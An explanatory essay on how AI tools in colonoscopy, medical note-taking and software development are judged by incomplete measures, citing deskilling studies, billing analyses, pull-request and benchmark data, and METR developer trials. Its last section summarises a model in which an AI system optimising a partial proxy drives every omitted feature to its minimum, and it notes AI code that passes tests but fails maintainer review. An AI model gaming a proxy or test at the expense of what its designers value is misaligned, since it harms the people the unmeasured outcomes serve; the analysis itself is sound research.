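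Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, was struck that the best performers seemed to decline most. Experts may have the most skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern. The 19 endoscopists averaged only about 42 examinations each in the first period, so some of those with the highest detection rates were probably lucky, and their rates would tend to fall at the next measurement.

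In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but disagree about its meaning. They argue that people naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and that an endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame may pay more attention to opening up folds or deciding which growths matter. The Polish data contain no evidence that the endoscopists improved at these or any other tasks. The letter's writers think practising less becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. They sensibly recommend recording detection rates with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the tool off.

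In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov wrote that trainees who learn with the software on might never develop a good search technique. In a reply to the letters, three of the study's authors agreed that trainees should be studied and called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

They also suggested that randomised trials may exaggerate the tool's benefit. The same doctors often examine both groups, so if using AI makes doctors worse without it, the comparison groups may have done badly for that reason. Hsu and colleagues happened to check for such a decline in their trial in Taiwan and found no sign of one. The detection rate in their comparison group was 52.9 percent in the first half of the trial and 53.7 percent in the second.

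### A trial that found no deskilling

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without an AI tool, then with one, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the Norwegian registry already records it and it doesn't require a pathologist.

| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
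|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they got it. The experienced endoscopists are the better comparison with the Polish ones, and their results changed little throughout.

This evidence also has gaps. The phases ran in a fixed order, and the inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase than in the first. They might have been expected to improve with that practice, so a steady result could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so chance could have strongly affected their results.

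Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after the tool was removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Doctors might search less carefully while they have regular help and recover once they know it has gone for good. The results could also differ because the Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish endoscopists had mostly stopped noticing tiny adenomas, the Norwegian trial would not have detected the same change.

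It is reasonable to suspect that experienced endoscopists lose skill when they use AI, but the evidence so far is one study with a weak design. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the tool, then have all of them examine patients unaided. Researchers have already run randomised experiments like this with students learning from AI tutors.

### Cancer, deaths and the guidelines

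No trial has yet shown whether these tools reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it. If 1 percent of patients develop cancer within ten years and a tool prevents 15 percent of those cases, a trial would need to follow tens of thousands of people in each group to detect the difference. Puig and Pellisé look to ACCEPT, the larger project that included the Polish centres, for evidence.

Until then, researchers rely on simulations that follow imaginary patients through years of screening. Puig and Pellisé summarise one that found widespread use of the tools could substantially increase the number of follow-up colonoscopies, with an uncertain net effect on cancer. Shinozaki and colleagues cite more optimistic work suggesting that the tools may prevent some cancers and save money. Researchers who build such models have to assume how many of the extra small adenomas would have become cancers, because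 the detection trials can't show this.

In 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy issued a weak recommendation in favour of the tools, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. The European society considered randomised trials, simulations and what patients want, and acknowledged that any effect on cancer and deaths was limited and uncertain. The American association's draft had also favoured the tools, according to Siddique, but the association changed the wording after heavy public comment. Zhou attributes the decision to very low certainty about the effect on cancer and deaths.

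The two bodies largely agree about what is known but differ on whether improving a surrogate endpoint is enough to recommend a tool whose effect on patients is still unmeasured. CAST is a good argument for waiting, but polyp-detecting software is much less likely than a heart drug to kill anyone. If the tools turn out not to prevent cancer, the main harms will probably be wasted money and unnecessary colonoscopies. The European position is therefore easier to defend for clinics with low detection rates, where the software can help more, than for clinics whose endoscopists already find most polyps.

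## AI note-taking and medical bills

AI note-taking can save a doctor work while raising costs for people who have never met that doctor, such as other customers of the same insurer. By contrast, the extra check-ups that follow AI-assisted colonoscopies affect patients the endoscopist has examined.

An *AI scribe* is software that records a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's watchdog agency, reports that the average American clinician works 57 hours a week, seven of them on administrative tasks. Health systems say they buy scribes to reduce administrative work and the burnout that comes with it.

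*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) describes how doctors use AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The doctor asks for the patient's consent and starts recording on a smartphone. A draft note soon appears in the patient's electronic record, and the doctor edits and signs it. Without a scribe, most doctors there wrote the note themselves, using templates and text copied from earlier notes.

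### Time saved and burnout

The evidence that scribes make doctors feel better is fairly good. In a randomised trial described in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual note-writing. Both scribe groups reported a significantly lower workload. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The review also warns that two products dominate the research and that scribes might not reduce burnout in every new setting.

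*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The study compared the same clinicians before and after, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The time savings are smaller. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a 2026 study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, compared clinicians at five academic centres who started using a scribe with colleagues who did not. According to Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, the 1,809 of 8,581 clinicians who chose to use a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes writing notes and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall, and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. The minutes are per eight hours of scheduled appointments, according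 to TechTarget. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes on notes.

Other estimates are lower. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites a saving of about two hours per physician a year.

It is also unclear whether scribes reduce doctors' after-hours work. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found no difference in after-hours writing time per appointment. At UCSF, after-hours work in the electronic record fell from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes per scheduled hour, but that study had no comparison group.

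The UCSF researchers also asked 252 physicians whether the scribe saved them time, and 86.5 percent thought it did. Their answers had no clear relationship with the change recorded in the computer logs. The researchers suggest that not having to remember the conversation may feel like saving time. If so, a doctor can benefit from a scribe without finishing any earlier.

### From the note to the bill

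American insurers pay for most office visits one at a time, and the note affects the price in three steps:

1. The note records what the doctor considered, decided and did.
2. A doctor or a specialist coder uses it to choose a *visit code*. For patients the practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 (level 1) to 99215 (level 5). The level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took.
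3. The insurer pays the price attached to that code. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, gives each service a number of *relative value units* (RVUs) and pays a fixed amount per unit.

Suppose a patient comes in with a sore knee, and the doctor also finds that her blood pressure is too high and changes her tablets. A tired doctor might write up the knee, mention the tablets briefly and bill level 3. An AI scribe records the whole discussion, and the fuller note may support level 4 for the same appointment.

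Bobby DuPre, a chief medical information officer quoted by Advisory Board, says burnt-out clinicians often write only enough to justify a level 3 visit. Some AI scribes suggest codes that the doctor would not have thought to add.

In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes, research chief at the data company Trilliant Health, used round prices of $100 and $130 to illustrate a visit moving up one billing level. These are not actual Medicare rates. At those prices, a hypothetical clinic would bill $30,000 more if 1,000 of its 10,000 visits moved up a level.

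| | Before the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Visits billed at $100 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Visits billed at $130 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | $1,120,000 | $1,150,000 |

The clinic earns $30,000 more, or 2.7 percent, for the same 10,000 appointments. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as a modest difference between codes, which would make the increase $10,000 to $40,000. A patient who pays 20 percent of the bill would owe $26 instead of $20. A study of the doctors' time and burnout would not measure these increases.

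### The UCSF billing study

The best published evidence on billing comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 UCSF physicians between January 2023 and April 2025, a period in which 698 of the physicians adopted an AI scribe and 867 did not. They measured how each adopter's billing changed and subtracted the change among non-adopters over the same weeks, so that a general rise in billing would not count as an effect of the scribe.

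Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they otherwise would have, worth $3,044 a year per physician at 2025 Medicare rates, and had 0.80 more visits a week. UCSF reported these increases as 5.8 percent in RVUs and 2.8 percent in visits, so roughly half of the extra billing seems to have come from seeing more patients, though the estimate for visits is imprecise. The other half came from billing more for each visit, and only that half is in dispute. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether it reflected additional services, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

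The two groups' billing had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible. But the physicians chose whether and when to start using a scribe. One who planned to take on more patients might have wanted a scribe for that reason, and would have billed more even without one. The results also come from a single health system, which had bought the scribes and gained the revenue.

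Insurers did not reject a larger share of the adopters' claims. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, a Becker's report, quotes two Stanford physicians who took this as evidence that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity". But the denial rate is a poor measure of honest billing, because an insurer that checks a claim usually compares the code with the note, and a note that exaggerated the visit could pass more easily than a brief, truthful one.

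Larger gains tend to come from sources closer to the vendors. PHTI cites a health system that earned an extra $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure. The number comes from a report on the financial returns from one company's scribe, Suki. The five-centre study found a gain of only $167 a month. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* says the study's lead author has advised Augmedix, which sells medical documentation services, but a vendor is unlikely to want a study to find a small gain.

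### Six health systems before and after

Trilliant Health examined a longer period, 2018 to 2024, using insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points among established patients and by 12 to 20 points among new ones. This is a rise in *coding intensity*, the tendency to bill similar numbers of patients at more complex and expensive levels.

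The study gives little reason to attribute the rise to scribes. It had no comparison group of health systems without them. The six systems adopted scribes at different times, and the analysis doesn't compare the timing of the billing changes with those dates. Use of the tools spread mainly towards the end of the period, so some of the increase probably came before that.

The rules also changed partway through, in 2021, when revised guidelines put less weight on recording the patient's history and examination and based the level on medical decision-making or total time. Doctors could bill at a higher level under the new rules without any new software. Trilliant separately compared 2021 with 2024, both after the change, and found that high-level billing for established patients still rose for every category of diagnosis. But doctors may have taken several years to get used to the new rules.

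An earlier Trilliant analysis found that the share of visits billed as 99214, or level 4, rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent across American physician offices between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is rough because that analysis covers one code rather than two, but it suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway.

Trilliant concludes that scribes probably corrected years of under-coding. It argues that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. Oakes says hospitals and health systems are generally the company's primary customers, and she acknowledges that there is no hard evidence either way. But several vendors could design products that lean towards higher codes without conspiring, simply because their customers want more revenue.

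### Better records or bigger bills

The main estimate from insurers covers hospital stays rather than office visits. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), whose member companies pay the claims, puts the cost of rising coding intensity at $942 million over two years. Recording an extra condition such as anaemia can move a hospital stay into a more expensive billing category. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* adds that BCBSA counted more than 55,000 additional complex cases, worth about $11,800 each to the hospitals.

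BCBSA stresses that treatment did not increase along with coding. Where coding rose fastest, hospitals classified more bowel operations as complex, but patients did not need intensive care, transfusions or repeat surgery more often. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* attributes an estimated $22 million in extra spending in maternity wards to one secondary diagnosis, with little sign of matching treatment. BCBSA infers AI's role from such patterns. In an earlier release, it wrote only that $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

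The American Hospital Association (AHA), whose members receive the money, rejects these claims in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It points to older and sicker patients, the changed coding rules and doctors' legal duty to code correctly. It cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. This evidence is partly circular because the index is calculated from the billing categories, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. AHA has stronger evidence for its claim that insurers also upcode. It cites a federal advisory body's finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

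Vendors and some researchers say that more complete notes explain the higher bills better than sicker patients do. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, write that busy clinicians commonly leave out longstanding conditions and understate how difficult their decisions were. If a patient always had mild anaemia and the hospital has only now started recording it, the bill will rise even though the treatment stays the same.

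BCBSA's evidence therefore counts against the hospitals' explanation that patients are sicker, since sicker patients should need more treatment and these apparently didn't. It doesn't count against their other explanation, that they are correcting old omissions. Treatment should stay flat whether hospitals are correcting omissions or padding their claims, so more billing data of this kind won't show which they are doing.

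Recordings of visits could show whether AI scribes raise billing levels by documenting work that doctors' own notes missed or by inflating bills. Researchers could take a random sample of recorded visits and ask independent coders to assign a billing level from the recording, from the scribe's note and from a note the doctor wrote unaided. If the scribe's note led to the same level as the recording while the doctor's own note led to a lower one, the old notes understated the work. If the scribe's note led to a higher level than the recording, the software is inflating bills. Dai and colleagues propose a simpler check, in which random audits compare the audio with the signed note. GAO notes that some tools don't keep recordings or transcripts, which would make such comparisons difficult.

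Randomised trials of AI scribes could also compare billing, and they would avoid the bias that arises when doctors choose whether to use a scribe. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes that may help show how much spending rises.

Even perfectly accurate notes could raise spending without improving care. Oakes, who believes the new codes are mostly correct, makes this point. Insurers can't fix that by catching fraud, because there may be none. They would have to pay less for each code, an approach that participants in PHTI's workshop generally supported. Better records might eventually improve care, for example by making sure the next doctor knows about the anaemia, but the billing studies did not measure patients' health.

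### Who pays

In the cost algorithm and the flattering chatbot, the people meant to benefit could be the ones who lost out. AI scribes are different because they can fully meet their goal. A doctor who feels less exhausted is better off, and a patient may get more eye contact. Any harm falls mostly on people whom a study of doctors' workloads has no reason to include, unless someone identifies them before choosing what to measure.

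Patients pay part of the added cost directly when they owe a percentage of a larger bill. Employers and workers pay the rest through insurance premiums, and taxpayers through Medicare. Actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI-enabled billing as the leading cause of rising costs for 2027, according to AJMC (2026). They work for insurers, which have an interest in blaming providers for higher premiums. But insurers set premiums from forecasts like these, so customers may pay more even if the forecast is wrong.

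Doctors who don't use AI scribes can lose money too. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Advisory Board, which the insurance group UnitedHealth owns through Optum, estimates that such programmes reduce payment by an average of about $50 a visit. The AHA complains that some insurers cut payments without reading the notes. PHTI says hospitals without AI tools are more often small, rural or independent. A rural doctor who has never overbilled but writes brief notes could therefore lose $50 on a difficult visit because large health systems elsewhere use AI scribes.

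## AI coding tools and measures of software output

The path from an AI coding tool to something a customer values is longer and less predictable than the three fixed steps from a medical note to a bill. Companies have judged the tools at many points along that path.

AI models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of a word, and suppliers usually charge by the token. A developer uses the model to write code and saves the work in small batches called *commits*. When the work is ready, the developer submits a *pull request*, which proposes changes to a shared codebase. Other developers can review it, ask for corrections and *merge* it into the main version. From time to time the team packages the merged changes as a *release*, which customers may or may not use.

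| What a company counts | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|
| Tokens used | Whether the AI's output was useful |
| Code written | Whether the project needed it |
| Pull requests submitted | Whether reviewers accept them |
| Pull requests merged | How carefully anyone checked them |
| Releases | How much each one contains, and whether anyone wants it |
| Downloads | How much the software helps the people who use it |

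The measures at the top are tempting to managers because they are available every day. Those at the bottom are closer to the goal, but they take longer to obtain and depend on many things besides the tool.

### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

Some employers strongly pressure developers to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

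Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and it tracked token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes MeshClaw, an in-house tool that let employees create AI agents that could sort email or launch new code. One employee said some people used it purely to increase their token count, and blamed the pressure to use AI.

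Amazon said the numbers did not affect performance reviews, but a second employee said managers looked at them anyway. Both could be true, though a manager who has seen a ranking may find it hard to forget. The claims about padding and managers come from unnamed employees, and nobody has published how many people ran pointless tasks.

Amazon scrapped the scheme in May 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). That article also dates the 80 percent target to May, while The Decoder suggests that the tracking began earlier in the year. The Human Resources Director article adds that employees at Meta had engaged in similar "tokenmaxxing", but doesn't describe Meta's scheme or how it ended.

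Token counts are easy to inflate. Suppose one developer asks for a single function and uses 5,000 tokens, while another sets an agent to summarise the same inbox all day and uses 5 million. The second developer's score is a thousand times higher. Inflating the count this way is closer to cheating than to honest success, at least when employees know the tasks are useless. Some, however, may have come to treat token use as the goal itself, which researchers call surrogation.

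Token use is a poor guide to output even when nobody deliberately inflates it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending may have replaced spending on Cursor, an older tool not included in these figures.

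### A company that doubled its pull requests

Merged pull requests are a better measure than tokens, because the work has to get through some kind of review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number each engineer merged per month within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. He and colleagues, who keep the company anonymous, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

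The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

The researchers estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing adopters with colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, the same kind of comparison used in the UCSF billing study. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use.

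The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave average effects of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

An engineer could also meet such a target by splitting one change into three pull requests, but the researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. That alone is weak evidence against splitting, since AI tools can write long code for small jobs, but the number of files per pull request didn't fall either. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

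Bug fixes grew faster than other work. Each developer submitted 2.6 times as many of them, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because more developers were submitting them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The table below applies the study's review rates to every 1,000 pull requests submitted in early 2025.

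| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Reviewed by a person without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers checked many of these, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company's headline metric measured the faster output but not the change in who reviewed it.

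It is unclear whether the change did any damage. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality once reviewers are more lenient or automated, and developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out less visible harm, such as faults that customers encounter or code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, so a team that reviews less may gradually stop understanding its own software.

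Other evidence on quality is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study of open-source projects in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports data from Faros AI covering 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, so it benefits when companies worry about such problems. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble modifying code that others had written with AI help than code written without it.

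The researchers recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. A company that did this would be using review as a guardrail metric.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records that helped show when people started using AI tools.

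The researchers matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with people who weren't recorded as using AI at the time would have been less reliable, because many of them may have been using it privately. The study covers tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three kinds increased their output by very different amounts at each stage:

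| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could report a gain of 180 percent by counting commits or 30 percent by counting releases, and both would be accurate. The study was not a randomised trial, and someone might start using an AI tool because they are about to begin a busy project. The researchers checked for this by testing whether adopting coding tools without AI appeared to have the same effect.

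They attribute this to human work limiting what extra code can achieve. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one input can replace the other, with zero meaning no replacement is possible.

A simplified version of their model shows what the estimate implies. Let *C* be the amount of code and *R* the amount of human review, both equal to 1 before the tool arrives. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then:

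output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by only 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount would not raise it further. If review doubles along with the code, output doubles too.

The company with the doubling target got around this limit by having AI do much of the reviewing. That truly increased review capacity if AI reviewers are as good as people, but if they are worse, some of the extra pull requests were merged because they were checked less well.

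Releases are also an imperfect measure. A team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year, however much it puts into each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, although it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers estimated from ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

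### Code that passes its tests

Companies that build AI models often measure coding ability by whether a model's code passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests AI agents' solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who run such projects would accept the code (METR, 2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good code, and found this for only one of the 27 problems involved. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

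The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68 percent of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, or change their minds, about a third of the time, so METR treated 68 percent as the highest score it could expect from an AI.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when people judged their work than when the automated tests did. Some of the rejected changes had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or failed to fix the original problem.

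The study could have made the AI look worse than it is. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But METR also helped the AI by telling the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking tests of its own. METR found weak evidence that scores from maintainers were improving more slowly than test scores, but this difference largely disappeared when it included only the best model available at each time.

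FrontierCode, a later benchmark published in June 2026, uses maintainers' standards from the start. According to a blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026), Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, recruited more than 20 maintainers to write the benchmark's criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced acceptable work on 13.4 percent of the hardest tasks. The tasks differ from those in METR's study and the figure covers only the hardest group, so it doesn't mean that models have got worse.

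Some errors are visible only to people who know the subject. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a case in which a physicist supervising an AI agent found a physically invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests.

### How fast developers think they are

A company with no good measure of output can ask its developers how much AI helps, but a trial METR ran in early 2025 gives strong reason to be cautious about their answers. eWeek's *Surprise* reports that sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

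*Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison's article for IBM, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. METR (2025) thought people's poor estimates were a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

That caution was justified. In a second trial, which started in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) found signs that AI now saved time:

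| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, from the original group (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. The trial required developers to do half their work without AI, and those who found it most useful were the least willing to do so. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

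METR (2026) found another gap, between speed and value, when it asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

Both answers could be correct, as a hypothetical week shows. A researcher spends 20 hours on important work that would have taken 30 hours without AI, and another 20 building charts and dashboards that would have taken 90. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 90 hours on the charts and dashboards, which are worth only as much to her as another 30 hours of important work done without AI. Her week is therefore worth 60 hours of such work, or 1.5 times as much as before.

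The survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

In late 2026 METR compared staff opinion at Anthropic with a wider measure of the company's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called these polls very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different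 things, since writing code faster doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run. The lower figure is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### Real gains and slow returns

Doubling the pace of research would still be a very large gain, and METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. There is also good evidence that earlier tools produced smaller gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises Cui and colleagues' three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with access to an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all.

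This pattern helps reconcile the experiments with METR's first trial, whose participants were experts on their own projects. The age of the code may matter too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a result that could be due to chance.

Using AI heavily doesn't guarantee a large gain in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers on GitHub, estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' contributions by only 3.6 percent. Many of those functions presumably replaced code that people would have written anyway.

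Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to measure the size of the work instead of counting pull requests. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. By their estimates, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. This method measures effort better than a simple count does, but it relies on AI estimates, and a change that would take a person a long time to write isn't necessarily worth having.

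Value may also lag behind output because organisations need time to adapt. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after they had reorganised work and trained people. App store data can also understate AI's benefits, because it leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell directly to other businesses.

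Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps have few users because they are poor or because customers haven't found them yet. Later data from the same stores could help settle this. Apps launched in 2025 should gain users in their second and third years if customers are slow to find them, but most won't if the apps are poor.

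## Why optimising an incomplete measure harms what it leaves out

A developer who has to double the number of pull requests she submits can save time by reviewing her colleagues' code less carefully. Economists explained this trade-off long before anyone used AI to write software.

In the standard theory, employers pay for output so that people work harder, although this makes workers' pay depend partly on luck. The theory had trouble explaining why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model that explains fixed wages even when employers can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their explanation is that most jobs combine several tasks, which compete for the worker's time and attention.

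Suppose a warehouse worker packs parcels and looks after the packing machine. Her employer can count parcels but can't easily tell how well she maintains the machine. If he pays her per parcel, every minute she spends on maintenance costs her money, and a higher rate encourages her to neglect the machine more. On a fixed wage she may pack fewer parcels, but she has no financial reason to neglect the machine. A strong incentive can therefore do more harm than none, even when the parcel count is accurate.

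A fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Engineers who train an AI system with a score cannot remove the score in the same way, because the system learns from it.

### A model of limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI. It describes the world as a list of *features*, such as a company's revenue or its users' well-being, and assumes that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the AI system a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the system changes the world step by step to increase the proxy's value.

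The paper's example resembles Facebook's News Feed. A designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. As the system optimises the proxy, the true value, which depends on all four features, rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting point. This happens whichever two features the designer picks.

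The first theorem in the paper is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy. The system could then use those resources to raise a measured feature, which would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

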